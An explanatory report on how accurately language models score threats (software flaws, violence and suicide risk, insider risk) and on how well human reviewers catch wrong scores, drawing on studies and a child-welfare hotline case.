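# Human review of threat scores produced with language models

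## What is a threat score, and where does a person check it?

Threat assessment means judging how likely and how serious a harm is, using evidence about a person, message, event or software flaw. The result is usually a number or category, called a threat score, that somebody acts on. For example, an administrator patches one server before another, an investigator opens a file, or a platform closes an account or calls the police. Organisations now give part of this work to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly because there are more cases than trained people can read. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that keeps the National Vulnerability Database, reported that submissions of software flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and that it had been unable to clear its backlog.

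A model assessor is a language model that assigns threat scores. A reviewer is a person who checks the model's score and can confirm or change it. The errors a reviewer could catch depend on the stage at which they check the score.

### Forms of threat assessment

Software flaws have the most formal scale. FIRST, an association of security teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3.1, in which an analyst picks a value for each of eight base metrics. Four concern how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. Three concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, scope, records whether the damage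 spreads beyond the vulnerable component. A fixed formula turns the eight values into a score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or more as critical. *CVE-2021-44228*, an entry in the catalogue of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a score of 10.0 for a flaw in the logging library Log4j that let attackers who controlled log messages run their own code.

A CVSS score is only part of a threat assessment. FIRST stresses that the score measures severity and should not be treated as a measure of risk, which also depends on factors such as possible injuries or financial loss.

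Assessments of violence risk rely more on the expert's judgement. In structured professional judgement, a clinician rates a fixed list of factors, then uses the ratings as a guide in forming an overall view. The HCR-20, a widely used instrument of this kind, lists 20 factors: ten from the person's history, five from their recent clinical state and five about their future circumstances. *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women* (Papalia, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) describes how prisons in the Australian state of Victoria use it. A clinician interviews the woman, reads her file, marks each factor as present, partly present or absent, and rates her risk as low, moderate or high. The instrument's guidelines discourage clinicians from adding the ratings up.

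Insider-risk scoring covers employees and contractors, who already have a valid login and might steal data or sabotage a system. The evidence comes mostly from activity logs. Suppose an engineer resigns on Monday and copies 40,000 files to a private drive on Tuesday night. Each event adds points to her score, which moves her up the list an investigator works through. She may be stealing designs or copying ten years of family photographs from her work laptop.

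On chat services and social networks, the case is a message or a conversation. A man who jokes that he will kill his brother may use much the same words as a man who means it. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), some risks become clear only over a long conversation, or across several, even though each message looks harmless on its own. The company's automated systems, which include language models that reason step by step, flag conversations, and trained staff then assess them in context.

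### From case file to action

A model that scores threats needs the case material and a written scale. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the public descriptions of more than 31,000 software flaws. They told each model to act as a cybersecurity expert, showed it two examples and asked for the eight CVSS values in a fixed format, but not for the overall score.

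An invented flaw shows the rest of the route. Its description reads: "A remote attacker can read any file on the server by sending one crafted request." The attack comes over the network, its complexity is low, and it needs neither privileges nor a user's help. Scope is unchanged, the loss of confidentiality is high, and integrity and availability do not suffer. Each value carries a weight, and the weights for ease of attack multiply:

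8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The damage comes to 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60. For a flaw with unchanged scope, the CVSS formula adds the two parts and rounds up to one decimal place, giving 7.5, a high score. Many model assessors also produce a rationale, a few sentences that give reasons for the ratings.

The last part is the threshold, the score at which the organisation acts. If the company that runs the server patches flaws scoring 7.0 or higher within a week and leaves the rest for the quarterly update, it will patch this flaw within a week.

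### Where errors enter

A scoring error is a threat score that differs from the reference score by enough to matter for the decision. The reference score is the one a study or an organisation takes as correct. A real threat that scores below the threshold is a missed threat, and a harmless case that scores at or above it is a false alarm.

A model can give the wrong score because its input is incomplete. Suppose the flaw works only for users who have logged in, and the description leaves that out. The correct total is then 6.5, but the model's 7.5 follows from the text, and a reviewer who has only the same text will probably agree with it. Jafarikhah and colleagues suspect that gaps like this caused many of the errors they counted, since descriptions often omit the privileges or configuration an attack requires. Part of their evidence is GPT-4o's explanation of its own errors, which is weak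 because a model's account of its mistakes is a poor guide to their cause. The overlap between models is stronger evidence. All six gave a wrong availability rating to the same 28.7% of entries, which is what missing information in the descriptions would produce. However, mistakes in the published scores, which the study treated as correct, would produce the same overlap.

A model can also misread a fact that is in the text. If the description contains the word "remote" but the model rates the attack as local, one weight falls from 0.85 to 0.55 and the total drops to 6.2, so the flaw isn't fixed until the quarterly update.

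A model can also have the facts right but apply the scale wrongly. For example, it might rate the loss of confidentiality as low, giving a score of 5.3, when the attacker can read every file on the server. A model that has never seen the full scale is especially likely to make this kind of mistake. Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, used the HCR-20 to compare three clinical criminologists with three language models from 2024 on ten invented offender cases. A later correction clarifies that the models did not receive the HCR-20 manual, which may explain some of their disagreement with the experts.

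Addition errors are the easiest to prevent, and people make them too. When Papalia and colleagues recomputed the HCR-20 scores in the Victorian prison database, they found minor errors, including incorrect sums of item scores. If the model supplies only the item ratings and ordinary software adds them up, these errors mostly go away.

A model can also give a correct score with a false rationale. In a side test on 1,000 flaws, Jafarikhah and colleagues added each flaw's public identification number to the prompt. Accuracy jumped because the models could retrieve the known ratings instead of working them out from the description. If the models had also written a rationale about attack vectors and privileges, it would have been a made-up account of how they reached the correct score. That does no harm in the single case, but a reviewer who has learned to trust such explanations can be misled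 when the next flaw is too new to have a published score.

Finally, the threshold may be in the wrong place. If the company acts only on scores of 9.0 or higher, the server stays open for months even when a score of 7.5 is correct. A reviewer who checks scores one by one won't find this mistake, because it is in the policy. The Victorian prisons also use a threshold. A clinician carries out a full HCR-20 assessment only if a woman scores 8 or more out of 20 on the historical factors.

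### How firm is the reference score?

Reference scores come from experts, from official records or from what happened later, and each of these has its own weakness.

Experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier scores. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated several metrics inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% of those gave different severity ratings. Among the users, 85% called CVSS inconsistent, though 80% still found it useful.

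Findings on violence risk are similar. Researchers often measure agreement between raters with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when the differences between raters are much larger than the differences between cases. Farber found 0.56 among the three criminologists and 0.79 among the three models. These figures are rough at best, because the study is a small pilot and its table of risk levels contains percentages that are impossible with 30 assessments per group. Even if the models do agree more, they aren't necessarily more accurate, since they may share a mistake. *Risk factors for violence among female forensic inpatients with schizophrenia* cites a median reliability between raters of 0.65 for the German version of the HCR-20, with a range from 0.41 to 0.76.

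Official records depend on the same kind of judgement. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 02/05/2026* (2026) compares the agency's ratings with those of Patchstack, a security company that submits flaws to the database. For one flaw, the two agreed on five of the eight metrics. Patchstack rated the loss of confidentiality as none, while NIST rated it as high because the entry listed nothing to limit it. They seem to have differed over how to score what a description leaves out, and a study that treated either score as correct would count the other as an error.

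Such second opinions are becoming rarer. Until April 2026, NIST gave every flaw its own severity score. It no longer routinely scores flaws that the submitter has already scored, so for many new flaws the submitter's score is the only official one.

Later outcomes can't always show whether a threat score was right, because an attack may have been prevented. If a clinician rates a prisoner as high risk and close supervision then keeps the prisoner from hurting anyone, the record looks the same as a false alarm. Records also miss some violence, since Papalia and colleagues, for example, counted police charges, which leave out unreported assaults. Few studies have measured the effect of intervention. The review *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* found that 64 of the 95 studies mainly about the instrument tested how well it predicts, while only one tested whether using it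 changed the amount of violence.

### Three positions for the reviewer

A reviewer can decide every case, with the model's score as advice. Farber proposes this for offender assessment. The model writes a first report with a baseline score, and the clinician adds what the model may have missed and makes the final assessment. A decision that departs from the model's score is called an override. Because the reviewer sees every case, they could in principle catch any threat the model misses and any false alarm. But the reviewer may show automation bias, the habit of following an automated recommendation even when the available evidence shows it is wrong. Reviewing every case also takes a lot of staff time, since reading a million conversations at one minute each would take about 16,700 hours.

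Large services therefore tend to have people review only selected cases. Routing is the rule that decides which cases go to a person, and the simplest rule sends every case the automated system flags. At OpenAI, staff dismiss a flagged conversation, treat it as a violation or escalate it. They investigate a limited number of cases more deeply, using structured criteria, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. NIST now reviews selectively too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, the agency still rescores a flaw if it judges that the submitter's score does not fit.

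The last place a person can check scores is after they have taken effect, by auditing a sample. NIST built a detailed scheme of this kind for the outside organisations that submit flaws. NIST's *How We Assess Acceptance Levels* describes a test that compares analysts' ratings with the organisation's own for its last 40 flaws, on eight metrics each. At least 304 of the 320 ratings, or 95%, must match for the highest level of trust. Patchstack had 254 matches, or 79.4%, which put it one level lower. Under the rules in *Understanding Acceptance Levels*, which predate the change of April 2026, scores from an organisation at the highest level went straight into the database, and analysts checked at least one submission in ten.

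The same design would work for a model assessor. An audit comes too late to help most of the cases it covers, but it produces an error rate and can include cases that nobody flagged. Audits and trials can also measure reviewers' catch rate (the share of wrong scores they correct) and wrongful override rate (the share of correct scores they change to wrong ones).

### One million conversations

Because real threats are rare, most of the conversations a model flags for review can be harmless even when the model is accurate. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 contain a real threat, and its model flags 95% of the real threats and 0.1% of the harmless conversations. The model catches 95 threats, misses 5, and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless conversations. Only about 8.7% of the roughly 1,095 flagged conversations contain a real threat.

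Thus, when a model seems 95% accurate, more than nine in ten of the flags its reviewers see are false alarms. The share of real threats among the flags depends on the base rate *p*, which is the proportion of all conversations that contain a threat, the proportion *s* of threats that the model finds, and the proportion *f* of harmless conversations that it flags.

share of flags that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

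Changing one quantity at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Situation | Real threats flagged | False alarms | Missed threats | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95 | about 1,000 | 5 | 8.7% |
| Model finds every threat | 100 | about 1,000 | 0 | 9.1% |
| Model wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 95 | about 100 | 5 | 48.7% |
| 1,000 real threats instead of 100 | 950 | about 1,000 | 50 | 48.7% |

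Catching every real threat would barely change the set of cases reviewers receive, but cutting wrongful flags tenfold would change it a great deal. So would a tenfold rise in real threats with the same model. A flagging system that did well in a test where half the cases were threats can therefore overwhelm its reviewers on ordinary traffic, where threats are rarer.

Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, clearing all 1,000 false alarms and confirming all 95 real threats, the other 5 threats stay missed because the reviewers never see those conversations. Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would hardly help. A one-in-ten sample would mean reading almost 100,000 conversations to find an average of 0.5 missed threats. Lowering the threshold might flag some of the five, but it would also give the same reviewers more false alarms to read.

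## What do language models get wrong when they score threats?

The example of the million conversations used a hypothetical model that missed 5% of threats. To measure real error rates, researchers give models cases that already have a reference score and count the differences. The results vary widely. In one study, the best model correctly rated where an attacker has to be to exploit a software flaw for 89% of flaws. In another, a model recognised as few as 6% of the people whom experts placed at very high risk of suicide. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the most capable is GPT-5, so today's models may well do better.

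### Software flaws, metric by metric

Jafarikhah and colleagues published the largest of these comparisons in December 2025. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3. The flaw descriptions were short, with a median of 271 characters. The table shows how often the models chose the published value. The "Guessing" column shows how often someone would match it by always picking the most common value.

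| Metric | Guessing | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Lowest of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 72.7% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 79.0% |
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 58.5% |
| User interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% | 87.9% | 75.2% |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% | 71.3% | 69.5% |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% | 74.0% | 56.5% |
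| Integrity | 37.3% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 55.7% |
| Availability | 39.7% | 68.0% | 66.1% | 51.1% |
| Average | 57.4% | 79.0% | 76.7% | 65.8% |

GPT-5's 85% accuracy on attack complexity, one of its best results, mostly reflects how rare difficult attacks are. About 84% of the flaws have low attack complexity, so a person who always wrote "low" would do about as well as GPT-5 and better than the other five models. The 85% is therefore a poor reason to trust GPT-5's score when an attack is difficult. Availability is its worst metric by raw accuracy, but there it beat guessing by 28 points.

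Many of the errors raise the score. Models often rated local attacks as network attacks, and often rated attacks as needing no user action when the user had to do something, such as open a file. The invented server flaw from the previous section scored 7.5. If the attack works only when a user clicks a link, the correct score is 6.5, and a model that leaves out the click raises a false alarm at a threshold of 7.0. Rating high attack complexity as low would turn a 5.9 into a 7.5. Scope errors often lower the score, because most of the models tended to choose "unchanged", which would turn a correct 8.6 for this flaw into 7.5.

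The overall score depends on all eight values, so the accuracy of a single metric makes the models look better than they are. GPT-5 got all eight right for at most 68% of the flaws, because that is its accuracy on availability alone. If its errors were independent, the share would be only about 15%, the product of the eight accuracies. The true figure is probably between the two, since errors are likely to cluster in badly described flaws. However, some wrong values barely change the overall score.

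### Is missing context to blame?

Jafarikhah and colleagues' tests only partly support their view that missing facts caused many of these errors. Longer descriptions did not lead to better ratings, nor did descriptions that named more products and organisations. In a side test, adding the affected product and the class of weakness to the prompt also made little difference. If missing context is the cause, the models need particular facts, such as whether the attacker must have an account. The researchers plan to add richer material of this kind but have not yet measured whether it helps.

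The paper reports that all six models misrated attack complexity for 17.9% of the flaws, but its accuracy table shows that GPT-5, one of the six, misrated it for only 15.3%. Both figures can't be right, because GPT-5 must have misrated every flaw that all six did. So the overlap between the models' errors, which seemed the better evidence, is also in doubt.

Language models may also make mistakes because they haven't learned how analysts usually score certain kinds of flaw. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises a study in which Marchiori and colleagues compared seven language models with classifiers, simpler and older programs that learn from flaws with known scores. The language models did better on attack vector and attack complexity, but the classifiers did better on confidentiality, integrity and availability. This was despite the language models' prompts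 including, according to Jafarikhah and colleagues, identification numbers that let a model look up known ratings. Classifiers can't read facts that are missing from a description either, but they can learn how analysts usually score similar flaws.

Training has a large effect on small models as well. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), an untrained model that wrote the severity category directly was right for 20.8% of 2,000 flaws. Accuracy rose to 43.5% when software worked out the category from the model's eight values, and to 69.6% after training on scored examples. A much simpler method that uses word frequencies reached 65.3%.

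In the same experiment, the untrained model was bad at arithmetic. The score it wrote down matched the one calculated from its own eight values in only 3.4% of cases. Calculating the score with software removes this mismatch, but the average distance from the published scores grew from 1.58 to 2.08 points, so the values themselves were also poor.

Longer descriptions alone do not make the scores accurate. Bug bounty reports, which outside researchers send to a company in the hope of a reward, usually explain a flaw at length, but their writers have a reason to make it sound serious. In *Narratives Mislead* (2026), GPT-4o reached 49.58% accuracy on such reports, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, reached at most 45.42%. Some of these errors are defensible readings of a vague case, but others contradict explicit definitions in the CVSS specification and would be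 wrong whatever context was added.

A 2026 model may do better, though the evidence is mixed. *Narratives Mislead* found no gain from more capable models, but its researchers left out the newest and most expensive ones, which they plan to test once they have the money. Jafarikhah and colleagues found that GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on all eight metrics, by six points on average. Models have probably improved further since then, but a company that wants to know by how much will have to run its own test.

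### When the evidence is scattered or contradictory

Scoring one flaw from one description is a narrower task than cyber threat intelligence, in which analysts gather reports about attacks, work out who is behind them and forecast what will happen next. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested three models on 350 threat reports and concluded that they were unreliable for this work.

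Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, sorted the models' failures by cause. They tested eight general models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and seven specialised for security. The 28 tasks ranged from matching an alert with a known flaw to proposing a defence.

The forecasting tasks come closest to threat scoring. Meng and colleagues scored several of them by the chance that a model ranks a random case where the event happened above a random case where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.82 when predicting which flaws attackers would exploit, but only 0.68 when predicting whether an attack campaign would escalate.

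The researchers found three classes of failure. One is spurious correlation, in which the model treats things that appear together as connected. For example, Microsoft's monthly security bulletins list many flaws under one product. When a threat report mentioned PrintNightmare, a Windows flaw listed in one of these bulletins, GPT-5 inferred that attackers had used all the flaws in the bulletin in the same campaign. A model that made this mistake when scoring threats would raise the scores of flaws nobody was exploiting.

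Contradictory knowledge means the sources disagree and the model picks the wrong one or changes its answer. During the Hafnium attacks on Microsoft's Exchange mail servers in 2021, some advisories presented the patch as a full solution. Others warned that the attackers had left behind web shells, small hidden programs that let them back in after the patch. A retrieval system using Alibaba's Qwen model produced a falsely confident assessment of the patch. The likely result is a missed threat, because a patched server would get a low score while the attackers still had access.

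The third class, constrained generalisation, covers threats that differ from those in the model's training data. After attackers exploited CVE-2023-23397, a flaw in Microsoft Outlook, a security agent named Cyber-Zero predicted that they would install Cobalt Strike, a well-known attack tool, but they had switched to a newer one, BumbleBee. Defenders who searched their network only for Cobalt Strike would have found nothing and might have judged the threat less serious.

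If the rates in the paper's summary figure follow the order of the classes, spurious correlations affected 20.4% of cases for the general models and 11.6% for the specialised ones, contradictory knowledge affected 35.9% and 26.4%, and constrained generalisation affected 33.7% and 31.1%. One case can fall into several classes, so the rates don't add up to a total failure rate. The specialised models have lower rates in all three classes, which seems inconsistent with the paper's text, where they are described as especially weak on new threats.

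### How Meng and colleagues reviewed the failures

Meng and colleagues had far more answers than they could read. They did not want a language model to judge them alone, because models tend to rationalise their own reasoning, so they had people read a small, carefully chosen subset of the answers.

The researchers began by deciding which answers had failed. Many of the tasks, such as writing a rule to detect an attack, have no single right answer, so a program measured how closely each answer matched a reference text, such as an official advisory. The researchers ranked the answers by this similarity score, divided the ranking into bands of 5% and read some answers from each band to learn which scores were typical of good and bad answers. They counted an unread answer as failed if its score fell in the range typical of bad answers, and people read more answers where the two ranges overlapped.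 In total, people read no more than 3% of the answers.

People drafted the list of failure types after reading a small sample of the failures. A language model then sorted the remaining failures into those types or "other". People read the failures under "other", added any new types to the list and ran the sorting again, until a round produced no new types. The final list has 15 types in the three classes.

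GPT-5, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 then each labelled every failure, saw the other three models' labels and labelled it again. A person made the decision if the models disagreed or if one of them changed its answer between rounds, which happened in under 1.8% of cases.

This procedure greatly reduces how much people have to read. With 10,000 answers, of which 3,000 failed, people would read at most 300 answers in the first step and about 54 cases in the last. But a correct answer in unusual words can get a low similarity score and count as a failure. In the last step, no person reads a case if all four models give it the same wrong label twice. Three of those four models were also among the models under test. Since people settled so few cases, the published rates depend mostly on the models' own labels.

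### Violence and suicide risk

Researchers have less to check the scores against when the case is a person. Farber had September 2024 versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini rate the ten invented offenders from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk). The models' average rating was 3.4, compared with 2.8 for the criminologists. Claude had the highest average, at 3.6. About 47% of the models' ratings were a 4 or a 5, compared with 30% of the criminologists'. If a prison closely supervised everyone rated 4 or higher, it would supervise far more people using the models' ratings than using the criminologists'.

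The models gave more weight to the past than the criminologists did. They mentioned prior violence 7.3 times on average, against 4.3 times for the criminologists, and the gaps were similar for substance abuse and mental disorders. In one case, a criminologist noted that the patient had controlled his impulses much better over the last six months, while Claude predicted from his history of violence that he would probably be violent again. The models also recommended intensive treatment about twice as often as the criminologists, and a gradual return to the community about half as often.

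Farber suggests that past violence stands out because a file records it as a plain fact, while a person's motivation to change is vague and depends on context. This is plausible, but the study can't test it. Without the manual, the models may also have relied on whatever was most obvious. The criminologists may have been too optimistic, but nobody can check who was right because the offenders were invented. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the published margin of error for a single criminologist is about half as wide as it should be for ten ratings with that much variation.

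A different model, Mixtral-8x7B, made the opposite mistake on real conversations. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) tested this fairly small open model on 100 chat histories from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. The task resembles a violence assessment. The rater marks 16 risk factors as present or absent, and a weighted sum places the person at one of four levels. Four trained raters supplied the reference score, and the researchers chose 25 cases from each level.

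Mixtral found between 6% and 31% of the very-high-risk cases, depending on the prompt and settings. It did worst when the prompt contained only the questions, without worked examples. With that prompt, it rated about half of the 75 people who were above the lowest risk level as low risk. Yet over 30 repetitions at the strictest setting, it gave the same people a very-high-risk rating every time. A company that tested such a model only by repeating the same question would conclude that it worked well.

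Some of the misses may have occurred because Mixtral received only excerpts of the conversations. For each question, a search step selected at most five passages of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). The median history in the very-high-risk group contained 370 messages from the young person and 303 from counsellors, so the excerpts may often have left out the decisive message. But Mixtral also failed when it had the evidence. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that the patient had confirmed a plan for suicide, then concluded that the patient had expressed no current suicidal thoughts.

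Models do much better on tidy summaries. For *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 people who had lived through suicidal thoughts or self-harm, violence by a partner, or substance misuse, and turned each person's answers into a short case description. Two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, named the right type of risk every time. The reference score for severity was each person's own rating of the danger they had been in.

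| Type of risk | Cases | GPT-4 agreed with the person | Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 52 | 80% | 78% |
| Partner violence | 50 | 88% | 86% |
| Substance misuse | 78 | 83% | 79% |

These conditions were easier than real ones because each description contained a single type of risk and GPT-4 had helped to polish the text it later scored. When 111 of the participants saw their descriptions again, they rated the accuracy at only 3.16 out of 5, so the severity ratings apply to events that the text described imperfectly. The paper's figures for agreement beyond chance are also higher than its figures for raw agreement, which is impossible with the ordinary version of that statistic, Cohen's kappa.

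The same team then had research assistants play 40 of these people in conversations with a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot asked every required question about suicide and self-harm, but only 87% of those about substance misuse. When a user wrote that they no longer took a substance, the chatbot sometimes skipped the questions about how often they had used it, without finding out when they had stopped. A threat score based on such a conversation would rely on incomplete information.

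### Insider risk and the expert who made mistakes

Gelman and Hastings (2025), in *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis*, looked for insider risk in anonymous employer reviews on Glassdoor. One expert scored 385 reviews from 0 (the worst risk) to 1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored the same reviews. The scale has five levels, from critical to nominal, each 0.2 wide. Each model's scores differed from the expert's by about 0.25 on average, more than a whole level.

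The most worrying gap between the expert's score and the models' scores was for a review by a software developer who wanted a more challenging job. The developer wrote that the company paid very well, but that no amount of money was "enough". The expert scored the review at 0.12, a critical risk. GPT-4o gave it 0.75, a low risk, and Claude gave it 0.85, a nominal risk, so by the expert's score both models missed a threat.

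The prompt probably contributed to this disagreement, because it used a scale of "insider threat sentiment" from completely negative to completely positive and left out the expert's definitions of the levels. A review can be friendly in tone and still come from someone with a motive to sell secrets. The expert's score is also debatable. Under the study's criteria, signs of a critical risk include a wish for revenge, a clear intention to do harm and knowledge of how to do it. The sentence about money shows none of these, and a second expert might have agreed with the models.

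Four of the five largest gaps between the models' scores and the expert's, which served as the reference, came from the expert's own mistakes. The expert had first given those reviews scores between 0.8 and 0.9, which means almost no risk. When the researchers had them scored again blind, the scores fell to between 0.35 and 0.47. But checking large gaps can only find mistakes that the models didn't share, and smaller mistakes by the expert may still be in the data.

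Gelman and Hastings also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 385 reviews, each to match a target score. The models' scores for these reviews differed from the targets by only 0.09 on average. The comparison isn't exact, because the models' scores were checked against the targets instead of an expert's scores, but it suggests that models score model-written text more accurately. A test on synthetic cases may therefore miss many of the errors that models would make on real ones.

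### Errors that recur across domains

Models are more accurate when the text states a fact outright than when they have to infer it. Thomas and colleagues saw this within a single scale. Mixtral's accuracy was 0.97 on whether a young person heard voices but only 0.62 on social withdrawal, although the human raters agreed closely on that factor. The accuracy measure gives equal weight to finding a factor when it is present and ruling it out when it is absent, so guessing gives 0.5. In the CVSS study, too, the models were more accurate at judging whether an attack needs a user's help than how much damage it would do.

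If a fact is missing or unclear, a model tends to give the usual answer. For example, it rates the attack as easy, or accepts a former user's statement that the problem is over. The usual answer is right most of the time, so this lowers accuracy only slightly in a large test. The errors occur in unusual cases, such as the one attack in six that is hard to carry out.

Another recurring error is to base a score on a prominent detail rather than on what that detail means. GPT-5 made this error with flaws listed in the same bulletin, Farber's models made it with old violence, and Claude and GPT-4o may have made it with a friendly review. In these cases, the file often contained evidence against the score, so a reviewer with the same file may notice the mistake.

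Correctly formatted output can still contain errors. *Trust But Verify* describes a test in which Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o converted 200 indicators of an attack, such as web addresses and file fingerprints, into a standard format. Every record was valid in that format, but both models left out or altered some of the fingerprints. If another model then scored those records, it would be using incomplete or incorrect evidence, and a format check would not reveal the errors.

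The direction of the errors differs between domains. Farber's models scored higher than the experts, while Mixtral mostly scored lower. Subtracting half a point from every score would bring Farber's models closer to the criminologists, but a similar correction to Mixtral's scores would miss even more of the people at very high risk.

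## Do human reviewers catch wrong scores?

Reviewers catch some wrong scores, and they seem to do best when they have their own evidence about the case. The best field study comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault put wrong risk scores on the staff's screens for about two and a half years. The scores came from a statistical model, not a language model. But like someone reviewing a model assessor's output, the staff saw a score, had other information about the family and could decide against the score.

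### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

People call the hotline to report suspected neglect or abuse of a child, and a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. From August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool showed the workers a score from 1 to 20. One of its statistical models estimates the risk that the county will remove a child from the home, and the other estimates the risk that somebody will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score from either model for any child in the report. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

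Scores could be wrong because some database queries gave the models a zero when the family's records contained something else. Suppose a mother has three earlier reports and a conviction, but the queries return zero for both. The screen might show a 12 when the correct data would have produced a 17. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calls the number on the screen the shown score. The assessed score is the one the models produce from the corrected data. The two scores were usually the same or close, and when they differed, the shown score tended to be too low.

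The researchers compared both scores with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports. They left out cases in which the workers had no choice, such as reports that the law required the county to investigate.

| What the worker saw | Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory flag | All flagged cases | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | Cases flagged by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Cases whose shown score was too low | almost 60% |
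| Score of 11 to 15 | Other cases | about 30% |

Among cases with shown scores of 11 to 15, workers investigated the underestimated ones about twice as often as the others, which they would not have done if they had followed the screen blindly. Of the cases they investigated in this band, more than half of the underestimated ones led the county to provide services, compared with 15% of the others. Workers investigated cases that should have had a mandatory flag about equally often whatever the screen showed, even when the shown removal score was more than 12 points too low.

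The workers did much worse with scores that were too high. Except in the top band, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored cases with the same shown score, so they showed little sign of noticing the error. The 57% for mistaken flags is weak evidence that they noticed some errors at the top of the scale. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a later paper with the same main title and a slightly different selection of cases, counted only 41 mistaken flags. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the gap between 57% and 66% could be chance.

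So the workers were better at catching likely missed threats than false alarms. The need for a supervisor's approval can't be the whole reason, because they could close an overestimated case below the flag without asking anyone. A more important reason may be that workers can find evidence of a wrong zero in the records, such as an earlier report, while a score that is too high may leave no such clue. The overestimates may also have been smaller.

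Fogliato and colleagues describe a 2012 study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient and discount those that were too harsh. This is the opposite of what happened in Allegheny, so that result doesn't show that reviewers in general correct low scores better than high ones.

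### Why the workers did well

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers could still open the county's records, which contained the correct information, and had time to read them. They think it also mattered that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool displayed a number without its inputs, and the researchers are unsure whether this helped or hurt. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or workers might have trusted the list and left the original records unopened.

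Later research somewhat weakened the case for experience as an explanation. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared newer workers with senior ones, who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool was introduced and 300 after. Newer workers followed the scores more closely, and senior workers investigated more cases at the same score. But the researchers found no evidence that experience helped workers compensate for the fault. Access to the records is therefore the better explanation, though neither study tested it directly.

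A bigger problem is that the fault affected some kinds of cases more than others. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from the details of a case how wrong its score would be. A false zero changes nothing for a family with no history, so the fault probably distorted scores most for families with long records. Those families may have been at higher risk than even their assessed scores suggested.

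The 2022 results fit this explanation. Among cases with the same assessed score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the shown score was too low as when it was correct. Workers who ignored the error would have investigated both groups equally often. Once investigated, the underestimated cases also had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. The workers evidently knew things about these families that neither score captured. It's harder to say how often they noticed a wrong score, because workers who listened to the call, read the records and hardly looked at the score would have produced similar figures.

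The workers still took some account of the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 65% of the cases that would have earned a mandatory flag and 61% of other cases. Afterwards, they investigated 77% of the cases with a mandatory flag and 49% of the rest.

The flag may also have misled workers. They were more likely to investigate the 41 wrongly flagged cases than similar cases without a flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result was statistically significant by the paper's standard. Both are compatible with the 57%, since workers may go against a mistaken flag in some cases and still investigate more often than they would have without it.

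Even when workers made the right decision, they didn't expose the fault. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the wrong inputs continued until February 2019 without the workers' knowledge. To a worker who sees one case at a time, a wrong score looks like one they simply disagree with. Someone comparing hundreds of overrides might have noticed that they were concentrated among families with long records.

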